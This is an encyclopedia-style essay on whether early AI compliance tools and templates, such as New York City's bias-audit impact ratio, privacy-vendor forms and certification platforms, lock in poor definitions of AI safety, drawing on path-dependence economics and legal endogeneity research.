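# Path dependence from early compliance tooling in AI safety practice

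## What compliance tools are and what the lock-in claim says

Path dependence from early compliance tooling is the idea that the first forms, metrics and software that firms use to comply with artificial intelligence (AI) rules can continue to determine what counts as safe AI after better methods exist. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. Compliance tooling is the software, forms and services that organisations buy or get free to meet a legal duty and prove they have met it. Most of it follows a regulatory template, which is a form, metric, threshold or test procedure that a law, regulator or standards body offers as a way to comply. A poor template may be hard to change once everyone has built for it.

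### From a legal duty to accepted evidence

Suppose an employer in New York City wants software that screens résumés and schedules interviews. City law forbids the employer to use it unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, so the employer asks the vendor for an audit. The vendor gives an auditor applicant records from several client firms. The auditor finds that the software selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The auditor then calculates the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women, it is 0.979. The auditor does the same for race and for combinations of race and sex, and the employer must post the results. These calculations don't measure whether the people selected could do the job. The example comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's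 *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets the minimum content of an audit.

The legal duty behind that number is far wider. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities by race, sex and other protected categories, but it does not define a disparity or a fair test. As Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* recounts, federal agencies filled that gap in 1978 with guidelines for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* then required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, a public summary of the results and notice to candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define a bias audit that an auditor could carry out. It chose a calculation that matches the 1978 guidelines, so the core of the template for AI hiring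 tools was already 45 years old when it was introduced.

Before settling the rule in April 2023, the department published drafts in September and December 2022 and took comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, it had first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, but the final rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that both methods miss differences elsewhere in the distribution and so cannot reliably detect bias. All four worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells bias audits.

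Sellers can think poorly of a template and still build products for it. Holistic AI later produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found for *Auditing the Audits*. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, are just as frank about their own product. They call the impact ratio "limited and misleading" as a test of fairness, though they grant that it is practical because an auditor can compute it without knowing which applicants were really qualified. Their company, Eticas.ai, has a general auditing platform that tracks error rates, drift over time and the effect of human decisions before and after the model runs. For New York it built a "lite" version at a fraction of the cost of a manual audit, and an employer who needs only the ratio has little reason to pay for more.

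The employer wants to keep using the software cheaply without giving evidence to a plaintiff. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit and requires no particular action, whatever the audit finds. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination suits can cost far more, so an employer may prefer to publish nothing. The study's 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it.

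Vendors and auditors stand to profit most from work they can reuse. The rule lets several employers rely on one audit if they contribute data or have never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues gathered 44 reports covering 116 audits, and three auditing firms wrote more than half of the reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably drew on the same underlying analyses. One auditor marked tools as having "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had marked one as failed.

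Auditors can do more than the rule requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule lets them decide whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria on the organisation's governance and risk assessment to the required ratio. But nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the sex and race categories on the city's list.

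The regulator comes last in the chain, and in New York it accepted the audits mostly by not objecting. The department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, yet three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, writing for an audit firm, report that the department cited limited resources, accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and declined to create a process for finding violations beyond complaints. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale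 tells clients to expect tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff and a research division. Tougher enforcement could weaken the template, but it could also entrench it, because an inspector can spot a missing ratio much faster than a misleading one.

### The kinds of tool and the rules that create demand

The ratio calculator is only one kind of product. The main kinds are these:

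- Metric calculators turn records of a system's decisions into a number. Besides the New York products there is Aequitas, which compares disparities between groups with set thresholds. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) counts it, with the New York ratio, among the established ways of auditing.
- Documentation forms give developers fixed headings to fill in. The best known is the model card, a short structured document on a model's uses, tests and limits.
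- Test suites run a prepared set of inputs through a model and score the outputs.
- Management-system checklists ask how the organisation works: who approves a system, who assesses its risks, what records they keep.
- Certification services send in an outsider who examines the organisation or product and issues a certificate.

Many companies sell several of these tools as one platform. *PASTA* (2026) compares such platforms and finds that questionnaires and checklists are one of two dominant ways of assessing compliance. VerifyWise charges $799 a month for five uses of AI and two rulebooks, OneTrust charges between $827 and $2,275 a month depending on the policy, and Collibra charges $170,000 a year. *Traccia* (2026), a paper that presents a competing product, describes Credo AI's "policy packs", one for each framework a customer must satisfy. So in a good part of this market, companies sell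 by the template. *Traccia*'s own software tags an AI system's running logs with the numbers of legal articles, so even a more technical product takes its categories from the rules.

Demand for compliance tools comes partly from binding law, such as New York City's rule. In January 2026, Illinois also began to require notice of AI use in employment decisions and to prohibit discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Demand also comes from voluntary documents, the best known of which are ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reports that American organisations rely on NIST because they have no general federal AI law to follow. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls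 NIST's supplement on generative AI the benchmark for grading AI risk management in practice.

The other large source of demand is the European Union's AI Act, which separates high-risk systems from general-purpose models. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement and border control, as well as AI safety components of certain regulated products. Their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, can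 do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Their developers have duties whatever the final use. Most must provide technical documentation, and developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks and report incidents. A firm that sells a résumé screener built on another company's language model is therefore responsible for the screener as a high-risk system, while the other company is responsible for the model.

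Free tools for checking compliance with the EU AI Act have spread quickly. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines websites that help software developers assess whether they comply, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. According to the study, a wrong answer at this stage can carry over into documentation, safeguards and release decisions. This carry-over is a form of path dependence within a single project.

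### What "safe" means in a template

Templates also define safety differently. Under Local Law 144, it means fair treatment, measured by comparing outcomes across groups. Under ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, it is closer to sound process, meaning that the organisation has assigned responsibility, assessed its risks and kept records. For developers who test general-purpose models, it is mostly the absence of dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone break into a computer network.

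A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough pool, but would be useless for hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found something close to this in some real audits, where the auditors had generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function. Likewise, a company can hold a certificate for its procedures while its model produces dangerous instructions, because the certificate covers only the procedures.

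Just Security attributes part of the difference to professional training. Engineers in AI safety ask how a system fails and how to measure that before release, while lawyers ask who is responsible and what process a person is owed. Just Security warns that when one group drafts a rule and the other only reviews it, the rule risks "locking in whichever vocabulary went first". That would be a deeper lock-in than a bad formula, because a city could replace the impact ratio with the best fairness metric available and still have no test for dangerous behaviour.

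### The claim in three parts

People who worry about lock-in usually assert three things at once, and each could be true without the others:

1. Persistence: early templates stay in use long after their faults are known.
2. Cause: they stay because firms have built, bought and learned tools around them, and not on merit.
3. Displacement: better methods lose users, money, staff or research as a result.

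In the strict sense, lock-in means that no single user gains by switching, even if all would gain by switching together. This sense belongs to the part of the claim about cause. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* instead uses the word for customers' dependence on a few dominant model suppliers. The two senses are distinct, since an employer could change its software supplier and keep the same template.

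The claim that templates persist would be false if regulators regularly revised or dropped them within a few years of learning their faults, and firms followed. New York's change to the scoring metric is weak evidence of this, because the department made it before anyone had to comply. The survival of a 1978 calculation is better evidence that templates persist.

However, the calculation's survival also counts against the claim that tooling is the cause. The calculation lasted for decades before Local Law 144 gave anyone a reason to sell audits under that law, so legal habit must explain much of its survival. Merit explains some of it too, since the ratio needs so little data. Employers who fear lawsuits also have their own reason to publish the bare minimum, whatever software they use. Showing that tooling is the cause would require finding users who prefer another method and could afford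 it, but stay with the old one because their auditors and regulators expect it and their software is built for it. The claim would fail if users kept the template even where switching took very little money or effort, or if rival methods did no better in a fair comparison.

Displacement is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what firms would have done without the rule. If an employer who buys a "lite" audit would otherwise have done no audit, the lite audit has not displaced a better method. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, found that staff often cite regulation to get company funding for responsible AI work. This is evidence against displacement in the total budget, but it doesn't show how the money is split between the required form and better methods. Growing investment in other methods where a template is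 already in force would be stronger evidence against displacement. The clearest evidence for it would be a firm that dropped a broad test once the law made a narrow one sufficient.

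## How an early choice can become hard to reverse

Economists developed the idea that people can stay with a poor method because everyone around them uses it. Their standard example is the typewriter keyboard, though they still disagree about whether the example is true. The disagreement matters for compliance tools because a firm that keeps an old audit method may be stuck with it, or may have worked out that changing costs more than it is worth.

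### The keyboard and its typists

The standard English keyboard layout, QWERTY, is named after its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars jammed when they followed each other too quickly, so he spent years rearranging the keys by trial and error. Remington, an arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They put every letter of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the brand name quickly. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 of them, and competitors were building typewriters that didn't need the layout.

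David places the turning point in the late 1880s, when touch typing arrived and typists learned it on Remington's keys. Three things then favoured QWERTY. The first, which David calls technical interrelatedness, was that a typewriter was worth more if trained typists could use it, and training was worth more if offices had the right machines. The second was economies of scale, since each new user made the system cheaper for the next. The third was that typists could not easily unlearn a layout, which made their investment nearly irreversible. Machines, however, had become cheap to convert, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

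Compliance may work similarly. A vendor can rewrite a bias calculator quickly, but the auditors, lawyers and officials who have learned to read an impact ratio would, like the typists, have to retrain. Their training may make a method harder to replace than the software does.

David went further and argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932. The experiments indicated that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

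### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the process a mathematical form. In the model of Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose at once and keep the choice. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A. The other half, type S, naturally prefer B. Each adopter gets a fixed value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology:

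| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the adopters so far, $r$ and $s$ are the bonuses, $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. While the race is close, everyone follows their own taste. An S adopter goes over to A when

$$a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

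R adopters already prefer A, so past this barrier everyone picks A. Each choice then adds to A's lead, so no later adopter has a reason to pick B. Likewise, every new adopter picks B once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

Between the barriers, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. It is certain to hit one barrier eventually, but the order of arrivals decides which. A's chance of winning is roughly the distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers:

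$$P(A) \approx \frac{s(a_R - b_R)}{s(a_R - b_R) + r(b_S - a_S)}.$$

Suppose both types value their favourite at 8 and the other technology at 5, and the bonus is 0.1 per adopter. Each barrier is then a lead of 30, and the two technologies have equal chances of winning. On average, it takes more than 900 adoptions before one wins. With a bonus of 0.5, the barrier falls to 6 and the average wait to about 40 adoptions. So in this model, an early lead is not always decisive. If auditors disagree strongly about methods and gain little from using the same one, several methods could stay in use for years.

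Without any bonus, each technology's market share approaches half. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that two technologies can also share the market if the bonus levels off. It also describes a simpler route to lock-in, which Arthur considers more common. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The 1978 calculation behind New York's audits is more like these examples than like an accident of timing.

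Once a technology is past its barrier, a small subsidy for its rival does nothing, because the gap in payoffs keeps growing. A subsidy large enough to work can drive the leader out altogether.

### Why nobody moves first

In a smaller example, sixty firms use method A, which has an intrinsic value of 5. Each firm also gains 0.1 for every firm using the same method, itself included, so each gets 11. Method B has an intrinsic value of 8. The firms are locked in, in the strict sense, because a firm that moves to B alone gets only 8.1, even though each would get 14 if all sixty moved together.

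Whether the firms should move depends on the cost of switching. If switching costs each firm 2, a joint move leaves each with 12 instead of 11. The lock-in is then remediable, meaning that the benefit of ending it exceeds the cost. If switching costs each firm 4, each ends up with 10 and would have done better to stay.

A coordinator wouldn't have to persuade all sixty firms. If moving costs 2, then once 25 firms have moved, the 26th gets 8.6 by following them and 8.5 by staying, and the advantage of moving grows as more firms move. But each of the first 25 would be better off for the moment if it waited. If moving costs 4, the rest will still follow once 35 firms have moved, but all sixty end up worse off. A regulator who pushes a majority of firms into a new method could cause this kind of harm.

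Newcomers have no old method to replace, so each gains the full 3 if the industry uses B. At a switching cost of 4, the sixty existing firms lose a total of 60, and the gains to more than 20 newcomers would outweigh that loss. But firms that don't exist yet can't compensate anyone or respond to a consultation. In a young industry such as AI auditing, most of the eventual users may not exist yet.

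In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analyzed when firms fail to make a change that would benefit them, a failure they called excess inertia. If all the firms want the same thing and know it, the first can move, confident that the others will follow, and excess inertia does not occur. If each is unsure what the others want, they may all wait, because each might be willing to follow but not keen enough to go first. Communication solves this when every firm privately wants the change, but it can make the inertia worse when some firms would lose by it.

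### What holds a compliance method in place

Compliance methods can likewise become more useful as more people use them. Auditors who have learned one method can sell it to more clients as demand grows. An official who has read fifty reports in one format reads the next one faster and notices what is missing. A customer who wants to compare two vendors needs the same measurement from both. Firms are also legally safer doing what others do, because a regulator that penalises one firm for following common practice has to explain why it didn't penalise the rest.

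These benefits grow with the number of users, though probably not without limit. Auditors and officials learn most from their first cases, and Arthur's point about benefits that level off suggests that neither group's experience alone would drive out every other method. The benefits of comparison and legal safety are more likely to keep growing, because any firm that leaves the common method becomes harder to compare with others and easier to single out.

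A firm can't recover the money it has already spent on a compliance platform, whichever method it uses next, so only the cost of replacing the platform should affect its choice. This is the firm's switching cost, like the 2 or 4 in the example, and it needn't rise as more firms adopt the same method. The network effect is on the vendor's side, because a vendor can spread the cost of one product over many customers.

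Institutions face a version of the typists' problem. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likened the codes that people in an organisation use to pass on information to durable machinery. He also argued that shared experience lets people predict each other's behaviour and coordinate without anyone in charge. An employer, an auditor and an official coordinate in this way when they all expect an impact ratio.

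The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once governments introduce them. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four reasons from Pierson's later book why politics is especially prone to this: it depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people in authority can use that authority to increase their own power, and it is complex and opaque. The last reason fits compliance well, because an employer can't tell which of two audits would have caught more discrimination as easily as a typist can tell which of two keyboards is faster.

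The law can also require a method, which nobody did for QWERTY. A New York employer who distrusts the impact ratio may add a better test but must by law keep the ratio, whatever software it has bought. The same authority lets a regulator reverse the choice by moving everyone to a new method on the same day, which typewriter makers could not do.

### The case against lock-in

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They wrote in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) that most claims for the Dvorak layout trace back to Dvorak himself, who was the Navy's leading expert in time-and-motion studies when it tested the layout. A later study for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, found little advantage in the layout and ended serious efforts to switch. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, typists stayed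 with QWERTY because the alternative was hardly better.

Their more general objection appears in Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three degrees of path dependence:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any other. Two equally good video formats compete, and one happens to win.
- Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
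- Third degree: people knew of a better option that was worth its full cost, or know of one now, and still don't get it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. Liebowitz and Margolis accuse other economists of proving the first or second degree and then claiming the third. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term "path dependence" had come to cover almost any process in which someone could find increasing returns.

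The distinction makes the New York case harder to classify. If the 1978 calculation was a reasonable choice for paper tests, its failings with software are second degree. Filippi and colleagues' 2023 criticism of the city's rule shows that people knew its faults by then. But the third degree also requires a known, better test that the city could have adopted at an acceptable cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that remediable errors can last. Arthur illustrated lock-in with a table in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once it has enough users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who know these payoffs can foresee that B will gain enough users, and choose it from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the mistake is second degree. A third-degree error can last only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from that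 knowledge. An owner of B could subsidise the first users and earn the money back from later ones, as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district.

Their evidence is the contest between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975, two years before VHS reached American shops, and had the market almost to itself. VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. It was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. *Consumer Reports* judged the VHS picture better in two of four reviews, Betamax better in one and the two equal in the other, although economists had often cited Betamax as the better format that lost. So the early leader lost to a product that buyers preferred. Both formats had owners willing to spend money on winning.

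### How far the objection reaches

Defenders of the keyboard story have answered only part of the criticism. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and electronic searches to test accounts of how QWERTY arose and found strong support for David and Arthur, but evidence about a layout's origins cannot establish that typists would gain by switching. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, later also criticized David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many readers' minds. The keyboard is good evidence that early events can have lasting effects, but not that the result was a remediable error.

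The theoretical objection is weaker than the historical one. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that informed adopters could all choose B, but in the example of the sixty firms, every firm knows all the numbers and still none gains by switching from A on its own. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that such coordination problems can occur. According to Arthur's 1989 article, rational expectations can even strengthen lock-in, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it.

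Switching costs can also recur. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes someone who gave up on a Dvorak keyboard because every Windows machine would need new drivers. A firm with an unusual audit method could face the same nuisance with each new customer and official. Recurring switching costs help explain why an early method persists, but they also mean that a better method must offer more benefit to justify the change.

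Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics of lock-in. In experiments recounted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan (2009) looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory can hardly reproduce years of professional training or the fear of a regulator.

The argument from ownership applies least well to compliance. Arthur's model assumes technologies that anyone may use and nobody controls, which describes a fairness formula reasonably well. Whoever invents a better formula can't charge for its use, so nobody has much reason to subsidise its first users. A regulator could take the owner's place, but it doesn't earn the gains from a better method and may be blamed if the change fails. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in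 in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

### A test for real cases

A compliance template is a case of remediable lock-in only if it meets four conditions:

1. A specific alternative does the template's job better, and firms could actually use it. A method that might have become better if someone had invested in it does not count, because nobody can prove or disprove such a claim.
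2. The law allows firms to use the alternative in place of the template. Otherwise the thing to explain is why lawmakers keep the rule.
3. Firms would switch if their auditors, customers and regulators did, but lose by switching alone.
4. The gain from a joint switch exceeds its whole cost, including retraining, new software, the loss of comparison with older results and the work of changing the rule.

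The reasons firms keep a method are easiest to see when a regulator starts to accept a second method or withdraws its support for the first. If firms switch quickly, they were waiting for permission, and their existing tools did little to stop them. If they don't switch, comparing new firms with established ones helps show why. When only the established firms keep the old method, the likely cause is the expense and effort of replacing software and habits. New firms have nothing to replace, so if they also choose the old method, the cause must be either what auditors and customers expect or the merits of the method itself.

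## How vendors' forms come to stand for the law

Firms keep a compliance method partly because courts and officials accept it as proof that they obeyed the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that in American employment law, employers had often devised the practices that courts came to accept as proof. She called this process legal endogeneity, in which regulated firms' compliance practices come to define what people take the law to require. The same process could give an early AI compliance form legal weight that no legislature chose to give it.

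### How employers' procedures became evidence

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes Edelman's account, which starts with a vague duty, in this case Title VII's ban on discrimination. Each firm's personnel managers and lawyers have to turn the ban into instructions. They see a lawsuit as the clearest danger, so they tend to read "do not discriminate" as "reduce the risk of a lawsuit".

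The firm then builds things that outsiders can see, such as a written policy, a diversity office and a complaints procedure. These measures spread quickly as personnel staff share them with colleagues elsewhere. Any of them may do good, but a firm can also adopt a policy and never enforce it, or set up a review board that rejects every complaint. Employees with a grievance now go first to the firm's own staff, in a process that resembles a court but has few of its protections. Managers can also change what the process is about. Edelman found that management writing on "diversity" put dress style and communication style alongside race and sex.

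Judges complete the process gradually. At first they mention an employer's procedures in their opinions, then they treat the procedures as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and eventually some treat the existence of procedures as enough to show that the employer did not. Two Supreme Court rulings encouraged this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court said that a grievance procedure did not protect an employer merely by existing, but that a better one could have helped the bank's case. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it gave employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies available. Both rulings leave room for courts to ask whether a procedure works, but Edelman argues that courts often stopped asking.

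In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges' deference to employers' procedures increased over the period, and was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that a court couldn't observe. This is good evidence that the procedures gained legal weight, but weaker evidence that they were ineffective, because judges are right to credit procedures that work, and court opinions reveal little about firms that nobody sued.

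Under legal endogeneity, a single influential ruling can make a form valuable to every firm at once, and a later ruling can remove that value. This process doesn't need the growing number of users that drives Arthur's model of competing technologies.

### How privacy vendors put the law into software

Waldman argues that privacy law is developing in the same way. His research drew on industry conferences from 2017 to 2019, interviews with privacy professionals, engineers and vendor executives, a survey, product demonstrations, webinars and trade journals.

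Privacy law imposes many vague duties. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires "privacy by design" but says little about what a designer must do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main privacy regulator in the United States, has accused companies of failing to give "adequate" notice but has never defined the word. The agency handles only about ten privacy cases a year, so a company can follow its own reading of the rules for a long time before anyone with authority examines it.

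Like Edelman's personnel managers, privacy professionals often framed these duties in terms of risk to the company. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need, which protects the people the data describes, but the profession's trade association presented this rule as a way to reduce the company's risk. Of 13 compliance professionals whom Waldman interviewed, 11 agreed with an executive who wanted records of everything as "a log when someone comes after us". A former Google employee recalled a manager explaining that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

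Software can spread one reading of the law to many firms. The GDPR requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data such as health records, but Waldman found no official text explaining what a user must do to make consent explicit. A programmer who builds a consent form still has to choose a method, perhaps a tick box or a typed statement. Every customer then gets that choice as a product feature, and may never learn that it was a legal judgement.

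Waldman reports in a ProMarket article that many vendors make such judgements without help from lawyers or privacy professionals. JLINC Labs had 13 employees, none of them lawyers, and advertised its product as making it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation". Nearly 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most products addressed no more than two or three of its requirements. FairWarning, which sells to health care providers, claimed more narrowly that its product fully covered five elements of a federal audit protocol and partly covered 26 more.

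Waldman's best example of the last step, acceptance by the authorities, is the FTC's system of outside assessments. The FTC's settlements with Google and Facebook required an assessment about every two years. Google's first assessor concluded that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. According to Waldman, the same reliance on company statements allowed Facebook to mislead the FTC repeatedly, and a new settlement in 2019 still let the assessor work entirely from documents Facebook supplied.

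Other examples are less convincing. Waldman counts it as deference when the FTC judges a company's data security by the custom of its industry. But in one of the cases cited, the FTC accused the advertising company ValueClick of failing to encrypt sensitive information to industry standards. The FTC used common practice as grounds to act against a firm that did less. Waldman also points to a 2000 complaint in which the FTC mentioned that the retailer Toysmart carried a privacy seal from a certifier, TRUSTe. In 2014 the FTC sued TRUSTe itself for skipping yearly checks it had promised, so any standing the seal had gained did not protect TRUSTe from enforcement.

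The research is better evidence of how vendors and compliance staff think than of what happens to anyone's data. Waldman met many of the interviewees at industry conferences and found others through earlier interviewees. The evidence about products comes largely from advertising, demonstrations and the vendors themselves, and the research does not compare firms that bought the software with similar firms that did not. Waldman accepts that many compliance structures restrain abuse, and in 2020 described the process as incomplete.

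Legislatures could complete this process without judges. Waldman, in *The New Privacy Law*, counted eleven proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in Congress and forty in the states over three years. Almost all relied on companies' internal compliance for ongoing supervision. Such a law would give companies' own structures an official role from the start.

### From privacy forms to AI governance

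The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) began publishing a directory of privacy technology vendors in January 2017. The first edition listed 51 vendors. Bracy (2017) reported 99 later that year in *Privacy Tech Vendor Report, v1.4, expands as quickly as the marketplace*. The 2018 edition listed 192, and the 2020 edition listed at least 343, according to TeckedIn's *IAPP 2020 Privacy Tech Vendor Report* (2020). The last count, in IAPP's *Privacy Tech Vendor Report* (2022), was 364, and the association no longer updates the directory.

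Most of the growth therefore came in the first four years. In AdExchanger's *The Privacy Tech Vendor Landscape Exploded In 2021* (2021), Bracy, the association's editorial director, dates the surge to the two years between when the GDPR passed and when it took effect. Dozens of vendors were thus selling products based on their own readings of the regulation before any regulator could enforce it. But the counts don't measure sales or quality, and some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search for vendors.

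Some of these companies now sell AI governance. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* describes a market of new firms and many existing ones that have expanded into it. OneTrust, one of the AI compliance platforms whose prices *PASTA* compared, began in privacy software. Vanta began in the related business of security compliance. In its investor research report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, Sacra expects AI governance to be Vanta's next big market.

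Inventories and questionnaires are the easiest tools to carry over from privacy to AI. IAPP's *How Privacy Tech Is Bought and Deployed* (2019) lists data mapping and privacy assessment among the products then on sale. A data map records what personal data a company holds and where it goes, and much the same software could record which AI systems a company uses and who is responsible for them. A privacy assessment asks a project team about risks and safeguards, and a vendor can turn it into an AI assessment by changing the questions. The 2026 report has a similar category for documentation, risk management and procurement, but it also has one for technical evaluation of a model's performance, robustness, safety and fairness, which has no equivalent on the 2019 list.

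A privacy vendor can therefore offer AI paperwork cheaply, but it has to build or buy the ability to test a model, so it has a reason to present AI safety as mainly record-keeping. But the similarity between product categories doesn't prove that a particular vendor reused its forms, or that its customers would otherwise have paid for tests.

Daniel Barber, chief executive of the privacy vendor DataGrail, discussed data processing agreements in VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* (2026). He said that these contracts, in which suppliers set out how they will handle personal data, should be a reliable guide to a supplier's AI risk but were no longer enough. Barber has a commercial interest in saying so, but that interest also gives a vendor a reason to improve the form.

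### The Delve allegations

The clearest recent warning about automated certification comes from security. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor describes and tests a company's security controls, while ISO 27001 is an international security standard. In March 2026, an anonymous critic published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), which accused the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which the auditors then approved without proper checks. Sacra puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493.

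Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Honest reports written from one template would also look alike, so a customer would struggle to tell from the report alone whether anyone had tested anything.

Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to rival platforms. Sacra expects Delve's customers to redo their certifications and established sellers such as Vanta to benefit. If so, customers will have changed suppliers but kept the same template. The scandal may still make buyers more careful, since companies that relied on flawed certificates could themselves face legal trouble, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

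### The case for ambiguity

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan came to a more hopeful view of vague law in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field. In Waldman's summary, these officers treated legal rules as a minimum. Some described themselves as stewards of other people's data and saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers, employees and society.

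On this account, ambiguity in the law gives such officers influence. If the law listed every required step, executives could hand the list to a junior employee. When the law requires something as open-ended as fair treatment of consumers, they need someone senior who can judge what regulators and the public will accept, and that person has grounds to ask for more than the minimum.

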